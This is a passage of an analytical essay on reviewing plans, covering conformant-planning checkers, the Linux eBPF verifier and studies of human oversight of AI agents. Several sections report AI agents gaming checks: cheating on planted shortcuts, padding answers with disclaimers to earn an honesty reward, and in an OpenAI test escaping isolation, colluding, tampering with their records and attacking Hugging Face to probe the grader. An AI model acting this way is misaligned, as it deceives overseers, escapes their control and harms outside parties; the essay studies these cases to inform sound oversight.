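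*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current AI agents cheat when honest work is difficult. Each task makes clear that the agent should do its own work, but also contains a clue to a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken by looking at what it shows, and the image's metadata points to a file with the answer. The agent counts as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the clue.

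The nine agents' average cheating rates across ten task categories ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Telling agents to do their own work often reduced cheating. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer ones. Because the researchers planted the opportunities to cheat, these rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

In one protein-design task, a checking tool rejected seven designs in a row from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. The model then found a file of a colleague's designs, wrote that it should not look at them, and opened the file in its next step. It had started as an honest planner and took the shortcut after repeated rejection, as one might expect when good plans are rare.

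Phan and colleagues also describe a training run that Anthropic rolled back. Agents in that run had learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Selecting for a grader's approval can produce this kind of behavior when the grader has a blind spot. The researchers cite earlier work with the same pattern, in which pushing a learned grader's scores too high made the outputs worse according to a stronger grader.

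Cheating can also distort measurements of what a model can do. According to a July 2026 article in eWeek, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated the length of the longest tasks GPT-5.6 Sol can handle. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

The most elaborate known attempt to fool a grader took place at OpenAI in July 2026, during a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and many worked together on ways to pass anyway.

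Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. They didn't submit flags made this way because they believed the grader would also read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They then tried to replace the target software with an easier version, tamper with their records and learn more about the grader. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to find clues about how the grader worked.

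The agents never found a general way around the check they feared, but OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so submitting the flags would have worked. METR found agents that reasoned explicitly about making an illegitimate result look legitimate. These agents were close to the hostile planner, although they aimed to pass the test rather than to cause harm. A system trained for approval can thus come to plan deliberately against its grader. The episode also suggests that uncertainty about the checker can hold a planner back, at least for a while.

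### Did anyone exploit hardness itself?

This evidence strongly supports the claim that planners under pressure for approval find their checkers' mistakes. It provides almost no support for a different claim, that planners find instances that are computationally hard to check. In each case, the weakness had another source:

| Case | Why the checker went wrong | What would have exposed the mistake |
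|---|---|---|
| KataGo | it had learned to misjudge rings of stones | an amateur's knowledge of Go |
| CheatBench | a correct answer doesn't show how the agent got it | the record of which files the agent opened |
| Reward for honesty | disclaimers raised the score | a person reading the answers |
| ExploitGym | a flag doesn't show how the agent got it | a reliable record of the agent's actions |

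Reviewing such records can still be expensive. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts. But that work grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, while the work in worst-case instances grows exponentially.

One group of CheatBench tasks involves hard computations, such as finding the two prime factors of a large number without using code. Six of the nine agents cheated every time in this category, either by reading a planted answer key or by running code. However, the computation was hard for the planner, while the checker only has to multiply the two factors together.

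Wentworth's household examples don't depend on hardness either. He writes that most real-world problems are outside NP, such as choosing the best fridge for his own long-term values. A commenter replied that this isn't a computational problem until someone can write down what "best" means, and that no amount of computing power would settle it. The fridge buyer lacks a good specification, which is a different problem from that of someone checking a sorting network, who has a perfect specification but may lack the time to apply it.

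The closest real example of exploiting a checker's running time comes from computer security and involved people, not AI planners. In 2003 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed that carefully chosen network traffic could trigger the worst-case running time of a data structure in the intrusion detector Bro, overloading it so that it failed to inspect much of the traffic it received. Looking up an entry in a table is an easy problem, so a better method removes this weakness. But if P ≠ NP, no method can solve every instance of a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time.

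There seems to be no published case of an AI planner getting a flawed plan approved because the plan was computationally hard to check. This is only weak evidence that it won't happen, because planners have had easier weaknesses to exploit, such as blind spots and answer keys, and because a successful case might go unnoticed, as Wentworth argued. If reviewers fix the easier weaknesses, plans that are hard to check may be among the few that remain.

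A planner might learn to produce plans that are hard to check even if it does not search for them. Suppose a reviewer uses a SAT checker with a ten-second limit and accepts any plan the checker has not refuted by then. Flawed plans that take longer to refute will pass more often, so training on the results could favour plans that are harder to check. If the reviewer instead rejected plans when time ran out, training would favour plans that are easier to check. Researchers could test this by training a planner against such a checker in a domain like sorting networks, where a slower exact check would show how many of the accepted plans were flawed. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

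## What if the reviewer rejects every plan it cannot check?

If a reviewer rejects every plan it cannot finish checking, along with the bad ones, nobody will mistake a plan that is too hard to check for a good one.

This rule needs a sound checker, meaning one that never accepts a flawed plan. The reviewer then accepts only plans that the checker has proved valid. Hardness still does harm, but by making the reviewer reject good plans rather than accept flawed ones. This is a serious reply to the pessimist, and its success depends mostly on how many good plans the reviewer rejects.

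### What the planner gains from hard plans

Suppose a planner submits 500 good plans and 500 flawed ones, and the checker finishes checking 80% of each kind within its time limit. A second planner submits the same mix but has learned to make every plan too hard to check in time.

| Reviewer's rule | First planner: good / flawed plans accepted | Second planner: good / flawed plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
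| Accept unless refuted | 500 / 100 | 500 / 500 |
| Accept only if proved | 400 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The second planner's trick gets all its flawed plans accepted under the first rule. Under the second rule, the reviewer rejects every plan that uses the trick, so the planner does best to submit plans that are easy to prove valid.

The theorem of Gutfreund and colleagues still applies to a sound checker with a polynomial time limit, but we derive a different outcome here. We can turn the checker into a SAT algorithm that answers "unsatisfiable" when the checker proves the plan valid and "satisfiable" otherwise. This algorithm is wrong only when the checker fails to prove that a valid plan is valid. The generator can still find these mistakes, but each one is a valid plan that the reviewer rejects, so it cannot be used for deception.

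### A fast check that errs only by refusing

The 0-approximation, the method that marks each fact as true, false or unknown, is a sound checker that always finishes quickly. It updates the marks after each action. A literal is known to hold after an action in two cases:

1. The action has a rule that makes the literal true, and all the rule's conditions are known to hold.
2. The literal was already known to hold, and every rule of the action that could undo it has a condition known to be false.

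The checker accepts the plan if each action's preconditions are known to hold when the plan reaches that action and all the goals are known to hold at the end. Checking takes one pass through the plan, however many starting states there are. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* proves that checking takes polynomial time even if the plan includes observations.

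The survey *Answer Set Planning* (2022) gives the general condition that makes such a method sound. The method may allow an action only if it is possible in every state that fits the current marks, and may then mark something as known only if it is true in every state that could result from the action. If each step meets this condition, so does the whole plan.

Palacios and Geffner illustrate the method with three facts, p, q and r. Only q is known at the start, and it is true. Action a makes r true if q is true, and makes p false if p is true. Action b makes p true if q is true. The goal is to make both p and r true, and the plan is "a, b".

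| Fact | Start | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | unknown | unknown | true |
| q | true | true | true |
| r | unknown | true | true |

The checker accepts the plan. It does not detect that p must be false after action a, which makes p false if it was true and leaves it false otherwise. This does no harm here, because b makes p true regardless.

In another of their examples, at least one of p and q is true at the start, but it isn't known which. Action a makes q true if p is true, and the goal is q. The plan "a" always works, because if p is true the action achieves q, and if p is false q is already true. But the checker starts with both facts unknown. Since p isn't known to be true, it can't conclude that a achieves q, so it rejects the plan. Accepting the plan would require reasoning by cases, and the 0-approximation has no way to record that at least one of two unknown facts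 is true.

### Adding a few cases

A reviewer can recover some rejected plans by running the check several times, once for each value of a well-chosen fact. Son and Tu (2006) explain this with a standard puzzle in *On the Completeness of Approximation Based Reasoning and Planning in Action Theories*. A package may contain an armed bomb, and a toilet may be clogged. Flushing unclogs the toilet. Dunking the package disarms any armed bomb in it and clogs the toilet, but is possible only if the toilet is unclogged.

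The plan "flush, dunk" always works, but the 0-approximation can't verify it because it treats whether the bomb is armed as unknown throughout. If the checker runs once assuming an armed bomb and once assuming none, both runs end with no armed bomb, and the reviewer can accept the plan. Splitting on whether the toilet is clogged wouldn't help.

Son and Tu give a quick way to choose which facts to split. A fact needs splitting if it and its negation can both affect the same goal or whether the same action is possible. With k such facts, 2ᵏ runs make the check complete. In most of the benchmarks they examined, k was zero or much smaller than the number of unknown facts. But in the switch plan, all three switches need splitting.

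They also compared a planner that used this method with a version that tracked every possible state. With 20 packages and one toilet, the first found a plan in 0.04 seconds, and the second found none in half an hour. The first also handled 100 packages and ten toilets in about seven seconds.

Splitting can be wasteful when uncertainties are independent. Palacios and Geffner point out that if each of n unknown facts affects a different goal, splitting still goes through all 2ⁿ combinations. Their translation K₁ considers the cases for each goal separately, so it needs only two per goal.

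Sometimes a small change to the model makes the extra cases unnecessary. "Dunking disarms the bomb if it is armed" and "after dunking, the bomb is not armed" describe the same behaviour, but the 0-approximation accepts the plan only with the second wording. Palacios and Geffner's planner makes such changes automatically.

### How often do cheap methods fail?

*Conformant Planning for Domains with Constraints* (Son, Tu and colleagues, 2005) reports that planners built on approximations of this kind were powerful enough for all the published benchmarks it used. It calls their theoretical incompleteness "a reasonable price for gaining efficiency". The planners timed out on two of the five logistics problems, which the paper attributes to weak search guidance.

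Four years later, Palacios and Geffner came to a less favourable conclusion, calling the 0-approximation "too weak" for the existing benchmarks. The two conclusions are compatible because Son and colleagues did not use the plain method. If clauses such as "f or g" and "p or q" described the starting state, their planners listed the four combinations and followed each one separately. The plain method can't reason by cases like this. Palacios and Geffner calculated the conformant width of 15 domains, and none had width 0, the only width at which the plain method is guaranteed to accept every valid plan.

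CPA(H), a later planner that also applied the 0-approximation to a list of cases, won a 2008 competition that used harder problems. It solved 76 of the 90 problems about finding and disposing of objects but only ten of the other 73, and Palacios and Geffner suspect that one of those ten was a recording error. These figures overstate how often a reviewer would refuse good plans, because a planner can also fail by not finding a plan.

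A complete method with a time limit doesn't avoid refusals either. Because of a bug, the competition version of Palacios and Geffner's planner used a computationally heavier translation on the disposal problems where K₁ would have been enough. Both translations are complete for those problems, but the planner solved 20 with the heavier one and 60 after they fixed the bug.

### Sorting networks in a different description

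In the sorting domain, a better description can greatly help a method that uses little computation, though it may still have drawbacks. The usual description has one fact for each position. Because the list could be all 0s or all 1s, the value at a given position never becomes known, so the 0-approximation rejects every sorting network. K₁ also finds no plan, and Palacios and Geffner's complete translation ran out of memory on a problem with only about 2,000 possible starting states.

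The other description, in which each fact records whether one entry is less than another, avoids this problem and let K₀ find networks for up to 20 entries. K₀ accepts the same plans as the 0-approximation, so those networks are all provably valid. Two other planners, Conformant-FF and POND, could use this description only for three entries or fewer.

It is easy to see why pairs help. The following rules are one natural way to write the domain, worked out here. After a comparison, the smaller of the two entries is known to be no greater than a third entry if either of the two was. The larger is known to be no greater than the third only if both were. The same reasoning works in the other direction, for a third entry that is no greater than one or both of the two. For three entries, the check proceeds as follows:

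| Positions compared | Pairs known to be in order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1–2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1–3, 2–3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 |

The checker accepts this network without looking at a single list.

With four entries, the checker rejects a valid network. The shortest networks for four entries have five comparators. One such network compares positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, then 2 and 3. Suppose the first two comparisons give a ≤ b and c ≤ d. The next two put the larger of a and c in position 3 and the larger of b and d in position 4. Positions 3 and 4 must then be in order, but the proof takes two cases. If the larger of a and c is a, it is no greater than b, and if it is c, it is no greater than d. The checker can't combine the cases, so it can't establish that the last two positions are in order.

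The checker does accept a network of six comparators that repeatedly moves the largest remaining entry to the end. This design works for any number of entries, and the checker always accepts it. For nine entries it needs 36 comparators, while the smallest correct network has 25. An engineer who used this checker would get a reliable network, but it might have 11 more comparators than necessary unless the checker also accepted a shorter design.

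### Refusal on a large scale

Linux already applies a strict rule to eBPF, a system that lets users run their own programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program could crash the machine or expose its data. Before a program runs, a checker called the verifier has to establish that it is safe on every input. Like a conformant plan, the program must work in circumstances that nobody knows in advance.

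According to *SafeBPF* (2024), the verifier also rejects any program of more than 4,096 instructions from an ordinary user, or more than a million from a privileged one, because analysing it would take too long. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, but the limit follows the same principle as treating a timeout as a refusal.

The eBPF verifier rejects some safe programs for much the same reason that the 0-approximation rejects some good plans. *Keel* (2026) explains that the verifier tracks values but not the relations between them. A planner can get some rejected plans accepted by supplying a proof with them, and two projects that supplied proofs with eBPF programs got the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs it had previously rejected.

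Developers have adapted to the verifier much as the incentive argument predicts. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) describes how they have to learn the verifier's internal workings and rewrite safe programs until they pass. Many of these changes are "workarounds solely to please the verifier". A strict checker can change what people produce, but the extra work doesn't necessarily make it better.

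Refusals are also hard to act on. A counterexample state shows the planner when its plan fails, but a checker that failed to find a proof has no such example. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections. In 47% of them, the developer received only a general error code. One error message had as many as nine causes. Even when a message gave a location, it was the point where the verifier stopped, not where the program lost the property required for the proof. Reviewers could make refusals easier to act on by reporting whether a plan was refuted or just undecided.

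### When refusing is expensive

The pessimist can answer that the plans people most want may be unusually hard to check. If a plan saves money by using one truck for ten deliveries instead of ten trucks, the uncertainties in those deliveries become linked. Similarly, the five-comparator network saves a comparator by relying on a fact that takes two cases to prove. Neither example shows how often better plans are harder to check, and a good plan can also be simple. But a planner rewarded only for getting plans accepted has a reason to submit modest plans that are easy to prove, even when a better plan exists.

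Whether a reviewer should accept an undecided plan depends on the stakes. Let q be the probability that the plan is good, G the gain if it is, H the harm if it is flawed, and C the cost of refusing it. Accepting has the better expected result if

q > (H − C) / (G + H)

Suppose accepting a good plan brings a gain of 1 and accepting a bad one does harm of 20. If refusing does no harm, the reviewer should accept only if the plan is more than 95% likely to be good. If a flood is approaching and refusing would do harm of 10, the threshold drops to 48%. Refusing undecided plans is therefore most attractive when doing nothing is safe or the reviewer has a simpler plan that a checker has already proved valid.

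Making exceptions is risky because q depends on the planner. Perhaps 90% of undecided plans have been good so far, because the planner had nothing to gain from submitting flawed ones. Once it learns that undecided plans pass in an emergency, it can again gain from submitting flawed plans that are hard to check, and the past record no longer gives a reliable value for q. Reviewers under competitive pressure might also make so many exceptions that the strict rule hardly applies.

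Linux offers some evidence that people do weaken strict checks, though for convenience rather than because of an emergency. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) notes that the verifier can't be too conservative, because it would then reject many valid programs. *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, a 2023 position paper, reports that developers have added helper functions, which it calls "escape hatches", to let eBPF programs do things the verifier's limits would otherwise rule out. The verifier's rules are as strict as before, but they cover less of what a program does. Because the verifier doesn't check what happens inside the helper functions, a program can pass and still do something unsafe.

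### How a flawed plan can still pass

If the reviewer makes no exceptions, a flawed plan can pass only because of an error in the checker or the model. A planner selected for getting its plans approved may find either kind of error, intentionally or not.

Errors in checkers are common enough to matter. *Keel* reports 13 previously unknown bugs in the program that checks proofs inside the Linux kernel. Some could make the kernel accept an unsafe program, and the paper shows that an attacker could use them to forge a proof of a false claim. Users were supposed to be able to trust the checker without trusting whoever wrote the proof. The paper's remedy is a new, formally verified proof checker. For plan review, a simple method such as the 0-approximation has an advantage because its rules fit in a few lines and are much easier to get right than a large solver.

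A correct proof can also fail to cover what happens when a program or plan runs. After the verifier approves an eBPF program, a compiler translates it into machine code, and *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) points out that a faulty translation can make the machine behave differently from the approved program. It adds that many practical risks arise while programs run, such as misused memory or two operations interfering with each other. Plans have the same weakness when the domain model leaves something out, such as a fourth switch behind the locked panel. A technician who knows the machine might notice the missing switch, but the checker wouldn't find it even with more time.

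## Do these measures of difficulty apply to human reviewers?

A person usually decides whether to go ahead with a plan even when a solver has checked it, and many people review plans without a solver. Reviewing a plan can be harder or easier for them than the complexity class of the validation problem suggests.

A 1,000-step plan with a known starting state and definite effects is formally the easiest kind to check, because one simulation settles the question. But a person who spent ten seconds on each step would need nearly three hours. If they made a mistake on an average of one step in 1,000, they would have only a 37% chance of checking the whole plan correctly. A one-step plan with five unknown facts has only 32 possible starting states, which a patient person could list in a table, even though the general problem is coNP-complete.

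Complexity classes describe how the work grows as problems get larger, but people can only handle small problems. The review *Uncertainty and computational complexity* therefore treats it as an empirical question whether the theory predicts anything about human performance.

### Experiments with three hard problems

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, studied three NP-complete problems. They gave satisfiability problems to 24 people and travelling-salesman problems to 23 others, and compared the results with an earlier experiment on the knapsack problem. In the satisfiability task, people saw a row of lights, each connected to three switch settings, and had to say whether some combination of switches would turn on all the lights. In the travelling-salesman task, they had to say whether a route within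 a given length could connect all the cities on a map. In the knapsack task, they had to say whether some of the items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit.

The researchers varied difficulty using the phase transition, near which random formulas take solvers longest. With five switches, half of the random formulas had a solution at 24 lights. Each person in the satisfiability group received 32 problems with 24 lights, half of them solvable, and 32 easier ones, 16 with 10 lights and 16 with 35. The researchers varied the travelling-salesman problems in the same way by changing the length limit, and the knapsack problems by changing the target value.

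| Problem | Size | Time limit | Correct answers | Odds of a correct answer at the halfway point, relative to easier problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 5 switches | 110 s | 87% | about 1/5 |
| Travelling salesman | 20 cities | 40 s | 85% | about 1/8 |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 s | 83% | about 1/4 |

Problems that are hard for solvers were thus also hard for people. In the two tasks where people could choose how long to spend, they spent longer on these problems, but the extra time didn't make up for the difficulty. Longer problems also took more time, about two seconds for each additional light, but length didn't clearly change accuracy.

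A second measure compares the limit in the question with the best achievable result. If the shortest route is 500 km, it is harder to say whether a route of 499 km exists than whether one of 400 km does. This measure explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between travelling-salesman problems and 47% between knapsack problems, but only 17% between satisfiability problems. It also doesn't help a reviewer much in advance, because calculating it requires solving the problem or a harder version of it.

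Since Franco and colleagues kept the size of each problem fixed, they didn't test how difficulty grows with size. *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* found that people did worse on knapsack problems with more items, as the theory suggests. But no experiment on people can use problems large enough to distinguish polynomial from exponential growth.

Other knapsack experiments show how much performance depends on the person and their method. In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, the average score was 78%, but individual scores ranged from 48% to 95%. *Not so smart?* used a simple shortcut to measure difficulty: keep adding the item with the highest value for its weight. A problem's difficulty was the number of items someone must already have chosen correctly before the shortcut gives the right answer. People did worse as this number rose.

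### Finding a solution and checking one

Most of these results are about finding a solution and don't carry over to checking one. Once someone proposes a route through 20 cities, the reviewer only has to add up the distances, however hard the route was to find. Checking becomes hard only if the planner also claims that no shorter route exists.

The satisfiability task is an exception, because it is equivalent to checking a one-step plan. Franco and colleagues don't discuss plans, but the equivalence follows from the DNF translation. Each light stays off under one combination of its three switches. Suppose pressing a start button starts a machine if the switches match any of these combinations. A setting that turns on every light matches none of them, so the machine doesn't start, and that setting is a counterexample state for the plan "press the start button".

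On this reading, people were more likely to miss a counterexample than to imagine one that wasn't there. Their odds of answering correctly were about a quarter as high when a solution existed, though each additional solution nearly doubled those odds. People are therefore most likely to accept a flawed plan when it fails from only one starting state, and random testing is also likely to miss such a flaw.

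Still, people did fairly well, even though they had less than two minutes per problem and could click only 20 times, too few to try all 32 combinations. Franco and colleagues infer that people rule out groups of possibilities by logic, somewhat as a clause-learning solver does.

### Plans that look right

People did much worse in a study of everyday plans that are trivial by any formal measure. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) recruited 248 people online to work with an AI assistant on six tasks, such as setting alarms and booking a flight. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, a far weaker model than today's. For each task, it wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans had faults.

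The researchers divided participants into four groups according to whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the assistant as it worked. Every participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the 63 people who could do neither and so judged the plans exactly as the assistant wrote them.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted it | Correct outcomes |
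|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | faulty | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | faulty | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | faulty | 90% | 44% |
| Weekday alarms | correct | 94% | 95% |
| Return flight | correct | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of participants trusted a faulty plan and 87% trusted a correct one, so their trust was almost no guide to the plan's quality. The study counts trusting any faulty plan as a mistake, which is harsh for the credit card plan, since it usually worked. The currency plan never worked, and only 11% of participants distrusted it. Participants in a pilot study had rated the three tasks with faulty plans as riskier than the others, but the higher stakes didn't make people suspicious enough.

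The currency plan put two transactions into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, and anyone who remembered it could have found the fault in seconds. But the plan covered everything the user had asked for and seemed well organised. One participant wrote of the plans, "I do not find any space for improvement".

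Letting people edit the plans helped only a little. On a five-point scale, the average quality of the currency plan rose from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, and 10–13% of outcomes were correct. The three plans that were correct before editing got worse; they already had the top score, so any change had to be downward. People who edited plans also found the work more demanding and felt less confident in the result.

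The trip to Japan shows a limit of approving plans in advance. The plan was correct, but the assistant then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in a study of 48 people, which compared four ways of supervising an AI agent on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people reviewed plans, but people's ability to correct such actions once they were visible didn't improve as much.

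### What makes review hard for people

Some mistakes are hard to notice because they involve something the plan doesn't mention. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology company to use an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three people noticed. Only two noticed that it had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

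In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways to summarise an agent's work. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. There were only 12 participants and each format came with different tasks, so the exact figures mean little. When explaining their mistakes, people often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

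Missing knowledge also makes review harder. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers work with an AI coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults were silent, meaning the code passed the automatic checks. Each program was a single short function that, like a conformant plan, had to work on every input. Participants fixed the silent fault in only 28 of 71 cases. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants' confidence gave little warning of their mistakes, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they got wrong.

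Earlier successes also made people less careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

In ordinary use, people may stop reviewing altogether. Many AI agents ask for permission before each action. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing what the agent showed them because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, when the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

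*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so experience doesn't simply make people more or less careful. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers also set limits in advance, help write the plan and watch the agent work. Someone who does all this may need to look less closely at each request.

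One remedy for fatigue is to have people approve a whole plan instead of each step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists among several ways to reduce interruptions. People then make fewer decisions, but each one covers more, and He and colleagues' results suggest that people may approve a faulty plan as readily as a good one.

Formal measures leave out most of these causes of difficulty:

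| What makes review hard | Example | How a formal measure treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,000 steps from a known start | easy, because one simulation is enough |
| Missing knowledge | the assistant performs one action per step | irrelevant, because the model contains the rule |
| Unstated assumptions | the family lives outside Washington | invisible, if the model assumes the same |
| Misplaced trust | a tidy plan that skips a transaction | irrelevant, because a checker ignores presentation |
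| Fatigue | hundreds of prompts per session | irrelevant, because each check is separate |
| Interacting unknowns | five switches that affect the same lights | counted, for example by conformant width |

In the last row, conformant width may be a good predictor of how hard a plan is for people to check, though nobody seems to have tested this. When all the uncertainties affect the same goal, a person has to keep track of combinations, and He and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that most people can handle only five to nine concepts at once.

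Permission prompts can resemble the switch plan, where the one action the reviewer sees reveals none of the difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run setup.py. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

### Reading a counterexample instead of the plan

A checker can take over the part of review that people seem to do worst, which is producing evidence that could reveal a fault. In one of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's balance but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose the fault, but testing a charge and a refund of the same amount would, because the balance should then be zero. Across all the silent faults, participants made some extra check in 65 of 71 cases but produced evidence that could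 reveal the fault in only 35. They recognised the fault in 30 of those 35.

If people recognised faults at that rate whenever a checker supplied the evidence, they would have caught about 61 of the 71. This estimate is probably too high, because participants who thought of the right test may have understood the task better than the others. But it suggests that people have more trouble finding a counterexample than understanding one.

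A counterexample state also makes a plan's length less of a problem. Because the SAT formula covers every step of the plan, the solver's answer includes the whole failed run. A program can use it to point to the first impossible action, or to the part of the goal that is false at the end, so the reviewer doesn't have to trace 1,000 steps. The program can also leave out facts that don't matter, so the reviewer reads "The plan fails if the parcel starts in room 7" instead of a list of 200 true and false values.

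The reviewer still has to judge whether this starting state could really occur. If room 7 has been locked for years, the plan may be fine and the model needs correcting. If the state is possible but rare, the reviewer has to weigh the harm of a failure against the extra resources a better plan would need.

A verdict that the plan is valid is harder to interpret, because it comes with no example. It covers only the stated goal and model, so the reviewer has to decide whether both are right. For the aquarium passes, a checker could confirm that the arithmetic was correct at non-resident prices without checking where the family lives.

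People may not be good at judging formal statements either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged machine-written assertions, which are statements about how a piece of code behaves. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations didn't help overall. A faulty goal or rule in a domain model might be just as hard to spot.

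A verdict can also make people overconfident. Dissanayake and colleagues told their participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, but one said that when the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." In a third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a new display that stated the requirements and assumptions helped 12 people find errors faster. It had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than with the old display.

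Reviewers can spread the work of judging a model over many plans when those plans share the model. If a warehouse uses the same model for 1,000 plans, its staff can justify spending a week examining the rules and comparing them with what happens on the floor. An assistant that exchanges currency one day and books a TV repair the next might need a new model for each task, and its user would probably examine the model no more carefully than they now examine the plan.
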